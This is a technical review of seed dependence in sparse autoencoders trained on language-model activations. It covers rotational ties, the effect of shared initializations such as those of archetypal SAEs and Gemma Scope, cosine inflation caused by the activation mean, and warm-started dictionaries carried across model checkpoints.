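Suppose activations have length one and are spread evenly around a circle. A TopK SAE has three latents with non-negative strengths, and only one can be active at a time. The best arrangement places the latents 120° apart. An activation at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent activates it with strength $\cos\theta$, leaving a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. This error is 0 for activations that point along a latent and 0.75 for those halfway between two, with an average of 0.29.

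Now rotate all three latents by 60°. Each new latent lies halfway between two old ones, so the activations that had the largest error now have none, and the reverse. The average is still 0.29. More generally, let $R$ be any rotation of the circle, and apply it to both the encoder and the decoder. The new SAE then treats $Rx$ exactly as the old one treated $x$:

$$\lVert Rx - \hat{x}_{\text{new}}(Rx)\rVert^2 = \lVert Rx - R\,\hat{x}_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

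Since $Rx$ is exactly as common as $x$, the expected loss doesn't change. An L1 penalty wouldn't favor either dictionary, because the latent strengths are also the same.

Suppose two runs each learn three latents spaced 120° apart in the same plane, with one set rotated 60° from the other. Each latent in the first run is then 60° from two latents in the second and 180° from the third, so its best cosine is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no latents match, even though both dictionaries span the same plane and reconstruct equally well. The threshold can also hide real differences, because it accepts angles up to about 46° and two such dictionaries can never be rotated more than 60° from each other. If each run's rotation were random, about 76% of pairs of runs would match on all three latents and the rest on none.

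Real activations are never perfectly even, so one rotation will usually be slightly better than the others. But the difference may be too small for a normal training run to move the latents to that rotation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a related prediction. Reordering and rescaling latents are an SAE's only exact symmetries, but within some subspaces the latents may also rotate with almost no increase in loss. The prediction is that, in those subspaces, the starting weights and the regularization decide whether runs agree on single directions, but matter less for whether they agree on the subspace as a whole.

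### The region that unstable latents share

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They measured the effective rank of a set of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the set fills:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the set extends along each of its main directions. If it extends equally along $r$ of them and not at all along the rest, the effective rank is $r$. In sets of equal size, stable latents had an effective rank of about 80% of the 768 available dimensions, latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs had 65%, and those that reappeared in at most 1% had 59%.

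This lower-rank region recurs across seeds. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. A classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions worked about equally well on another, though its F1 score was only around 0.7 out of a possible 1.

The region is much larger than the plane in the circle example. It covers 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and two sets of directions that each fill that much of the same space must overlap considerably. The overlap is consistent with ties between dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the latents can rotate freely within the region.

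Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared low-dimensional region could cause instability by building artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 features. Eighty features had general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces learned for them were clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance.

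A follow-up test helps separate the two causes. The experimenters selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true confined directions than the SAE's own latents were, so the data contained information about those directions. But when the experimenters fixed these improved directions in the decoder and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not increase, as would be expected if the two dictionaries were tied on reconstruction.

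Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain all of the instability, even in this test. If four latents are spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, so most latents confined to the plane would find a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. A match rate of one quarter suggests that many of the learned latents also point partly out of the plane and mix in other features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that ambiguity within a low-rank region is enough to produce unstable latents, but that they haven't shown that it causes every unstable latent in a real model.

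### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

A language model might place many activations in the same plane because a concept varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports several such concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface with hue running around it. The model also uses these shapes. When the experimenters moved an activation gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

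A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a loop in more than one way. A small, fixed group of latents can span the plane that contains the loop, with their strengths varying together as the activation moves around it. Or each latent can cover one stretch of the loop. The stretches can begin anywhere, and they can be few and wide or many and narrow. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that the result depended on $k$, the number of active latents. When $k$ was low, unrelated shapes shared latents. Near $k=4$, a compact group of latents spanned each shape, and at higher values many redundant latents covered each shape.

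None of the five types of SAE trained on Llama represented each shape with a compact group of latents. The SAEs needed many more latents than the shape had dimensions, and individual latents responded to limited, overlapping parts of it. For the shape representing calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

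Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds may produce "different but equally valid" sets of latents. Paulo and Belrose had similarly suggested that each seed might lead to a different linear approximation of a nonlinear feature. The argument is plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments compare types of SAE and levels of sparsity, not seeds. A direct test would train several SAEs that differ only in seed and check whether the latents for days shift around the loop while the loop stays in place.

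Adding latents doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a concept fills a subspace of several dimensions, and a dictionary has one latent along each perpendicular axis plus a spare that duplicates one of them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, with an L1 penalty, turning the spare latent to a new angle within the subspace lowers the loss. The loss therefore continues to favor latents at intermediate angles, and training never arrives at a natural set of axes.

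### Splitting and merging

The width of the dictionary is also a choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Latents that reduced the smaller SAE's error carried information it had missed, while those that increased the error duplicated information it already had.

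Larger SAEs had both new latents and variations on latents from smaller SAEs. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other latents were narrower versions of one in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of its latents at once, as if training had merged them.

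An example from the paper shows why merging happens. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and only one active at a time. The second option is sparser, so training a wide SAE will favour it, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

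To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its latents on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The breakdowns are partial, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives the right units and that researchers should choose the width that suits their task.

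Their experiments vary width, not seed, but the same choice can arise between seeds at a fixed width. Suppose the model has two unrelated families of concepts, each built like the colours and shapes and equally common, and the SAE has 15 latents. It can use nine merged latents for the first family and six separate ones for the second, or the reverse. Both dictionaries have the same loss, so the starting weights may determine which one training finds. If one family is slightly more common, the tie becomes a pair of unequal local optima, and a run can still end up in the worse one. Ties and local optima may therefore be hard to tell apart on real data.

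Some splitting should happen in every run because the objective requires it. Dorrell proves that, in the idealized L1 problem, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another is active. It therefore can't contain both a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and one for a particular kind of base64 text. Two runs may split base64 text the same way even if the language model stores the broad category as one feature.

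A related failure, absorption, occurs when a narrow latent fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a latent for dogs might stop firing on border collies because border collies have their own latent. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because longer training increases absorption but also leads runs with different seeds to learn more of the same features.

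### When a sparse dictionary is provably unique

Mathematicians worked out conditions for a unique sparse dictionary long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The central one is the spark condition. For a dictionary $D$ and any two lists of latent strengths $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ active latents each, it requires that

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'.$$

This holds when every set of $2k$ latent directions is linearly independent, meaning no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that checking this condition is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for a large dictionary.

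The condition makes the latent strengths unique for a given dictionary. The theorem that Song and colleagues use guarantees a unique dictionary only if reconstruction is also perfect and the data include a specially chosen set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active. That is 940,800 activations for 16 latents with 3 active, and about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In their smallest experiment, which also had 16 latents with 3 active, TopK SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000 activations.

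Features that share a plane violate the spark condition because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The 20 confined features in Gerasimov and colleagues' test violate it for this reason. The circle example, with one active latent, satisfies the condition but does not meet the requirement of perfect reconstruction.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a more forgiving theorem, which allows some reconstruction error and only considers combinations of latents that actually occur. Take any two activations and the set of latents active on either. For every $z$ that uses only those latents, the dictionary must roughly preserve length:

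$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

Latents must also occur in varied enough combinations that each one is sometimes the only latent two activations share. When several latents are active together, the proportions between their strengths must vary. If two SAEs meet these conditions, their dictionaries and latent strengths are nearly the same, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

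Real activations are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. Hierarchies break the condition about varied combinations if the dictionary contains both levels. Two texts that share "border collie" also share "dog", so "border collie" is never the only latent they have in common. The error is also far from zero, at 0.166 for the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length one. Length preservation was imperfect too, but this may matter less. On artificial data with clustered features, the five-step SAEs preserved length even less well but had an error of only 0.040 and an agreement of 0.93.

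The conditions could still hold for part of a dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test, the SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, even with 20 others present that broke the spark condition. A real layer could likewise contain many features that the data determine uniquely and others that they don't. That would fit the two-peaked distribution of feature reappearance in GPT-2.

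### One true dictionary or many useful ones

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. On their view, finding features means dividing the space into useful categories, which can themselves be divided further. In their experiments, larger SAEs agreed less than smaller ones, whereas they should agree more if SAEs were converging on a universal list. Some orphan latents are also interpretable, so interpretability is not evidence that a latent belongs to such a list. The work on curved concepts and on splitting strengthens their case by explaining how several good decompositions could exist.

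Their explanation is that the loss has many local optima. This supports the conclusion less than ties for the lowest loss would, because there could still be a single best dictionary that training repeatedly fails to find.

Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs is attainable and that researchers should demand it. Their own TopK SAEs agreed well without any mechanism to align the runs. They also point out that much existing work depends on stable latents. Researchers adjust latents to steer a model, remove them to erase knowledge, and build circuits out of them. If latents change with the seed, researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch, and a safety claim may depend on a chance initialization. Even researchers who see a dictionary only as a useful tool should prefer one whose latents recur across runs. Song and colleagues therefore want papers to report agreement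 alongside reconstruction error, ideally broken down by how often latents fire.

Agreement alone isn't evidence of truth, which is the weakness of this position. On the circle, requiring the first latent to point north would make every run identical but reveal nothing more about the activations. Methods that force agreement can break ties just as arbitrarily.

In the circle example, both sets of three latents describe the plane correctly, and they conflict only if a researcher reads each set as the list of units the model uses. This contradicts the stricter claim in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can't both be correct if they produce different candidate mechanisms. For activations like these, runs need to agree only on the subspace. Song and colleagues include agreement between subspaces among the broader kinds of consistency that still need a definition and a measure.

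## Starting points that make separate runs look alike

Separate runs can produce similar dictionaries just because they started from the same weights. If two runs begin with identical dictionaries and training moves each one only a little, they will still be close at the end, whether or not the activations determine a single dictionary. Shared starts are easy to overlook because they often come from sensible choices, such as taking the starting weights from the data or using one seed for a whole project.

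### Why researchers start from the data

Starting latents at sampled activations was originally attractive because it sped up training. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given feature. An activation made of eight equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, with each of them. A latent that starts at such an activation is therefore much closer to a feature and less likely to be dead. Rare features benefit least, because a random sample of activations may not contain them.

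Researchers can also start latents at cluster centres. The k-means algorithm divides the activations into a chosen number of groups, whose averages are the centres. Averaging keeps what the activations in a group have in common and tends to cancel the rest. A third source of starting points is principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a 2025 paper on sparse dictionary learning, describes a recent method that sets a network's first-layer weights from principal components.

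Whether each run samples its own data points affects path dependence. Stevens's recipe blends data points with random vectors, and a new seed picks different data points. Two runs with different seeds therefore start in the same dense regions, but with different latents. If both runs instead load the same saved list of cluster centres, each latent starts at exactly the same point in both.

Even when runs take a starting point from the data, their agreement can come from training. Delisle and Tan took only one latent's starting direction from the data, yet many more of the most important latents recurred across runs. The shared start could explain the agreement on that one latent, but training must have produced most of the rest.

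### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to remove seed dependence from SAEs trained on image models. In one example, the second most important latent for pictures of rabbits had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its match in another run. They argued that ordinary latents can drift into directions unrelated to the data, so they required each latent to be a weighted average of real activations, which places it in the data's convex hull. The constraint comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994.

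Averaging over every activation would cost too much, so Fel and colleagues first reduced the data to 32,000 k-means centres. With these centres as the rows of a fixed matrix $C$, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta .$$

Each row of $D$ is one latent's direction. Row $i$ of $W$ holds the weights latent $i$ uses to mix the centres, and $\Lambda_i$ lets the latent move up to $\delta$ outside the hull. Training changes $W$ and $\Lambda$ but never $C$.

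Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 latents on the image model DINOv2 in four runs that differed only in seed. They matched latents one to one between runs and measured agreement as the mean cosine similarity of the matched pairs. The archetypal SAE scored 0.927 and an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.542, though they explained almost the same share of variance (89.3% and 89.5%). The researchers attributed the higher agreement to the archetypal SAE's geometric constraint.

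Their theoretical argument for this is weak. They prove that if two datasets $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, two archetypal dictionaries with $k$ latents, one built from each dataset, satisfy

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\lVert A\rVert_F, \lVert A'\rVert_F),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two runs on identical data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the second term remains and is large. It only reflects the fact that an average of data points can't be longer than the longest of them. Ordinary dictionaries with directions of length one obey a similar bound, $\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le 2\sqrt{k}$, and they still disagree. There was also a reason to expect trouble: *Archetypal Analysis++*, a paper on the older statistical method, reports that it has poor local minima and needs a good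 starting point.

The code that Fel and colleagues published with the method sets $W$ to the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ to zero. Latent 1 then has all its weight on centre 1, latent 2 on centre 2, and so on, so the starting dictionary is a list of centres. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes* that runs sharing the same centres therefore have identical dictionaries before training begins. Their encoders and the order of their data still differ, but the stability score is computed only from the decoder.

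### Separating the constraint from the start

To find out which ingredient produced the agreement, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs under four conditions. They used the public example that accompanies the archetypal SAE, which takes DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Distance here is one minus the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement:

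| Condition | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, started at the centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal with the constraint switched off | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary TopK, started at the centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

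The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. Switching off the constraint freezes $W$ and removes the limit on $\Lambda$, so the dictionary becomes a free matrix that starts at the centres, as in an ordinary TopK SAE initialized there. With the same seeds, the two programs perform the same calculations. The two rows therefore count as one result, and their agreement confirms only that the code works as intended.

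That result undermines the original explanation. Starting ordinary SAEs at shared centres, without the constraint, reduced the distance between runs by 84% on DINOv2 and 44% on Pythia. Adding the constraint increased the distance again and made reconstruction worse, especially on Pythia.

The study is small, however. Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images and one layer of one language model, tried only the public example's settings, and trained for 20 passes through the data. Their DINOv2 SAEs also explained far less variance than the 89% that Fel and colleagues reported in their full experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images. The constraint might help with other settings or longer training. But in the original comparison, the archetypal SAEs shared a starting dictionary while the ordinary SAEs started from random ones, so the results can't show that the constraint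 helps.

As of early December 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites the finding without disputing it. Li centres the activations and trains each SAE from its own seed, which avoids both problems that Brzozowski and Chung raise.

Li also shows why agreement between decoders can mislead even without a shared start. In one check, Li copied SAEs and moved the encoder rows to different latents, but kept every decoder direction the same. Each original latent still had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match in the copy, but the matching latent responded to different inputs. Removing the match never came close to reproducing the effect of removing the original latent.

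Archetypal SAEs may have other advantages. Fel and colleagues built test images from four objects each and checked whether single latents could distinguish the objects. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs 81%. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about such benefits. Here too, the natural comparison is an ordinary SAE started at the same centres.

### Distance throughout training

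A stability score compares finished dictionaries, so it can't show whether two runs converged during training or were similar from the start. Brzozowski and Chung therefore trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents, and measured the distance between their dictionaries every 100 steps. Each time, they found every latent's nearest neighbour in the other run, subtracted the cosine similarity from one and averaged the results. They used nearest neighbours because one-to-one matching at every step would have taken too long. They plotted the average distance against the number of tokens seen.

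The ordinary TopK SAEs started from different random weights. The distance between them was high at first and fell steadily to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. The distance between the archetypal SAEs that started at shared centres stayed at zero throughout. In a third pair, Brzozowski and Chung kept the archetypal constraint but drew the mixing weights and offsets at random for each run. The distance between these runs fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, about twice the final distance between the ordinary SAEs.

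They therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement between finished runs whatever its cause, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points grow more alike during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data lead the runs to a common answer, and a pair of runs that starts at distance zero can't provide that evidence.

The loss $(a+b-3)^2$ gives a small example. Two runs that both start at $(0,0)$ end at $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the distance between them is always zero. That looks like perfect stability, although the loss has infinitely many minima. If one run starts at $(0,0)$ and the other at $(4,0)$, the second ends at $(3.5, -0.5)$, and the distance between them falls from 4 to about 2.8 and levels off. Training removes the difference in $a+b$, but the difference in $a-b$ remains because the loss doesn't depend on it. A distance curve that levels off above zero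 can therefore mean that the runs found equally good solutions, although runs stuck in different local optima would produce the same shape.

The archetypal runs with random starts may not have been a fair test of the constraint. A random mixture of thousands of centres usually lies close to their overall average, which is a poor place for a latent to begin. A better test would use more centres than latents (this experiment had 4,096 of each) and start each run from a different selection of centres, so that both runs had sensible but separate starting dictionaries. The flat line at zero should also be read cautiously, because archetypal SAEs with a shared start ended 0.170 apart on the same layer in the ablation table. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, which may explain the difference.

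These plots need a baseline, because even unrelated dictionaries have some similar latents. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.13, or a distance of 0.87. The archetypal runs with random starts therefore began about as far apart as unrelated dictionaries. Liu derives such a baseline mathematically in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and finds that it predicts the similarity of random dictionaries to within 0.03%.

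Liu's experiments also show that agreement between seeds depends on when it is measured. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction loss of TopK SAEs settled by epoch 20, when agreement was still no better than chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. A researcher who stopped training once the loss had settled would have badly underestimated the final agreement.

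Agreement between runs can also be misleadingly high early in training. When Liu resampled dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level reached without resampling, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have suggested that resampling fixes seed dependence. The early jump may have occurred because resampling restarts latents at data points, which can briefly put them in similar positions in both runs.

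### Which randomness each study varied

"Different seeds" means different things in different studies, as this comparison shows:

| Study | Starting decoder | Starting encoder | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | varied | varied | fixed |
| Song and colleagues | varied | varied | fixed |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | varied | varied | fixed |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | varied | varied | varied |
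| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | fixed | varied | varied |

It can be hard to tell what separate runs share without reading the code. Brzozowski and Chung based the entry for Song and colleagues on the latter's public code, which fixes the random seed for the data before training and then gives each SAE its own seed for its weights, so every run sees the same batches.

A fixed start can be useful. If two runs share all their starting weights and differ only in data order, any distance between them at the end measures the effect of order alone. It is a mistake to compare that distance with one between runs whose starting weights also differed.

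The ordinary SAEs that Fel and colleagues trained for comparison had no dead latents, and the L1 SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE, scoring 0.710 against 0.542. This fits the idea that dead latents lowered the L1 scores of Song and colleagues, although Fel and colleagues' L1 SAE also reconstructed less well than their TopK SAE.

### When a large mean makes directions look alike

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions from the origin. If all activations lie far from the origin on the same side, the directions pointing to them are all similar. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars appear close together in the sky even though they are far apart.

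To see the size of the effect, write two latents as $\mu + a$ and $\mu + b$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $a$ and $b$ are the parts that distinguish them. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have the same length $s$ and are perpendicular to $\mu$. If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $c$, the cosine between the full latents is

$$m + (1-m)\,c, \qquad m = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

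Unrelated latents, with $c = 0$, therefore have a cosine of $m$ instead of zero. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.362 between pairs of k-means centres of Pythia-160M activations. Subtracting the mean activation from the data reduced this average to 0.002. On DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

An average of 0.362 requires a mean only about three quarters as long as $s$. A mean of this length also makes the usual threshold easier to reach. With $m = 0.362$, two latents have a cosine of 0.7 when the parts that distinguish them have a cosine of only 0.53. The distortion is greatest for pairs that have little in common and zero for identical latents, whose cosine is already 1.

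The problem mainly affects dictionaries whose latents stay close to the data, as archetypal ones do. An ordinary SAE can store the mean in its bias, so its latents can point elsewhere. Even a mean too small to kill many latents can distort cosines. Simon and colleagues found that subtracting the mean barely changed the number of dead latents on Pythia, where the average cosine between centres was 0.362.

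It is unclear whether the mean affected the original archetypal results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which would have removed the problem. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public example or the accompanying code library. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because the coordinate axes of a language model's activations are arbitrary and rescaling them changes the shape of the convex hull.

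Even if the data were not centred, the mean can't explain most of the reported stability. With $m = 0.298$, a score of 0.927 would fall to about 0.90 after centring, still far above the 0.542 for TopK. The shared start is a much better explanation, and Brzozowski and Chung say their main conclusion doesn't depend on the problem with cosines.

### One seed for every Gemma Scope SAE

A shared start can also create agreement between SAEs trained on different layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) followed features from one layer to the next in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They matched the latents of neighbouring layers one-to-one by their weights and had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. In the early layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The share rose after layer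 10, and from there a latent's meaning typically persisted for about five layers.

Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection used the same initialization seed. SAEs of the same size would therefore have started with the same random directions, regardless of layer. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this shared seed. The concern matters beyond one paper because later work has extended this matching into graphs of how features flow through a model, as Gerasimov and colleagues note.

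The shared seed probably explains only part of the agreement. If latents had stayed near their common starting directions, latent 5 in one layer would resemble latent 5 in the next. But Balagansky and colleagues found large differences when they compared same-numbered latents without matching them first. Agreement also fell as the distance between layers grew, even though layers 10 and 25 shared a seed just as layers 10 and 11 did. The model's structure explains this decline more easily, because each layer adds to the running total it receives, which keeps the activations of neighbouring layers similar. These results are averages, so a minority of latents could still match because of the shared seed.

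The numbering of latents can help test whether two runs shared a starting point. In independent runs the numbering is arbitrary, so a random one-to-one pairing of 16,384 latents would contain, on average, just one pair with the same number. Far more such pairs would suggest a shared start. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* that an SAE started from another SAE's weights can keep its numbering through training. They trained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, starting from Gemma Scope's weights. To see how learning to use images had changed each latent, they compared it with the latent of the same number in the original SAE. This works only if latents keep their numbers, which they checked by matching the two full dictionaries. Counting same-number pairs in the cross-layer matches would require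 no new training.

Retraining would give a firmer answer. Researchers could train SAEs with seeds A and B on both layer 19 and layer 20 of Gemma 2, keeping everything else fixed. They would then match features between the two layers twice, once using the same seed for both layers and once using different seeds. Any same-seed agreement beyond that found with different seeds would be due to the shared start. No one appears to have published this experiment.

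The closest available evidence comes from a smaller model, Pythia-70M. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on its layers with two seeds and compared the spaces formed by matched latents. The pattern of similarity across layers resembled the one from comparing a single set of SAEs with itself, so some of the cross-layer structure persisted across seeds. But SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds had an average similarity score of only 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

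## Dictionaries carried from one model checkpoint to the next

Developers save copies of a language model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when the model learned a feature, or what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset) did to it. To compare them, a researcher needs a dictionary for each checkpoint and a way to tell which latents correspond. A warm start provides both with little compute, because a copy of the previous checkpoint's SAE needs only brief training on the next one's activations. Latent 512 in the copy starts out as latent 512 in the old SAE, so the researcher can follow it through the whole series without any matching.

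The copying also makes the results ambiguous. If latent 512 responds to legal citations at ten checkpoints in a row, the model may have represented legal citations throughout. But the latent may also have persisted only because its weights were copied, in which case training a dictionary from scratch on the tenth checkpoint would not have produced it.

### How copied weights persist

A small change to the loss $(a+b-3)^2$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the target moves as the model trains, so that the tool minimizes $(a+b-s_t)^2$ at checkpoint $t$, each time starting from its previous answer. As before, training never changes the difference $d = a - b$, so

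$$a_t = \frac{s_t + d}{2}, \qquad b_t = \frac{s_t - d}{2}.$$

The sum $s$ follows the model, but the random start still determines the difference $d$, however many checkpoints lie in between. Agreement between chains about a change can also mislead. If $s$ rises from 3 to 5, $a$ rises from 1.5 to 2.5 in a chain with $d=0$ and from 3.5 to 4.5 in a chain with $d=4$. Both chains show $a$ rising by 1, but the data determine only that $s$ rose by 2, and gradient descent split that increase evenly.

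SAEs can carry their initial random choices forward in the same way when several dictionaries fit equally well. Dead latents are an extreme case. They never move under the ordinary loss, so a latent that is dead on the new checkpoint has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with its earlier version, just like a perfectly preserved latent. Short training has a similar but milder effect, because a latent can't move far in a few steps.

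### A warm start that mainly saved time

In some settings, the starting weights have no visible effect. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by mixing known features, so they could compare any dictionary with those features. Their method alternates between solving for each activation's latent strengths with the dictionary held fixed and updating the dictionary. They ran it once from a random dictionary and once from the decoder of a trained SAE.

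They scored each result by correlating the strength of every latent with that of every true feature and taking the best one-to-one matching. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, apart from order and scale. With 100 features, tested on combinations absent from the training data, the run that started from a TopK SAE began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. The run that started from random values began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting with decoders from ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs saved about 20 to 50 rounds. The final score was the same whether the run started from an SAE or from random values.

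Two dictionaries that both score close to 1 must be close to each other, so in this case the warm start saved time without changing the answer much. This is partly because solving for the latent strengths is a convex problem, and 100 iterations gave the same result whether they began at zero or at the SAE's own output. Updating the dictionary is non-convex, so the result depends on the setting. With 5,000 or more features, the warm start lost its advantage and neither start produced a good dictionary. The learned directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

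Equal scores mean much less at that level, because two dictionaries can be equally wrong in different ways. Many SAEs for language models have 16,000 latents or more, and nobody has a list of true features to check those latents against.

### SAE-Track

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used warm starts to follow latents throughout a language model's pretraining. Its method, SAE-Track, trains one SAE from random weights on the untrained model and starts each later SAE from the weights of the one before. In the paper's Pythia-410M example, the first SAE trains on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. Across the schedule's 57 checkpoints, this takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE trained on 300 million.

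To justify the method, they prove that activations change little in one step of the model's training:

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the largest gradient norm, and $L$ limits how fast activations change with the weights. The bound covers a single step. Later in the schedule, neighbouring SAEs are 5,000 steps apart, so the same argument gives a bound 5,000 times as large. The theorem supports warm-starting but doesn't guarantee that latent 512 keeps its meaning.

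Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level latents, which respond mostly to one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, such as one for user authentication that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level latents were present even in the untrained model, while concept-level latents formed gradually and then settled. Among 256 randomly chosen latents, some kept their original token, some shifted to another meaning, and some started as noise and developed a meaning. One latent fired on "firm" as both an adjective and a noun at first, but by the end fired only where the word meant a company.

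They also measured how a latent's examples draw together. For latent $i$, they took the examples that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them, and looked up the model's activations for those same examples at every earlier checkpoint $t$. The progress measure is

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}\big(\text{examples of latent } i\big) - \overline{\cos}\big(\text{random examples}\big),$$

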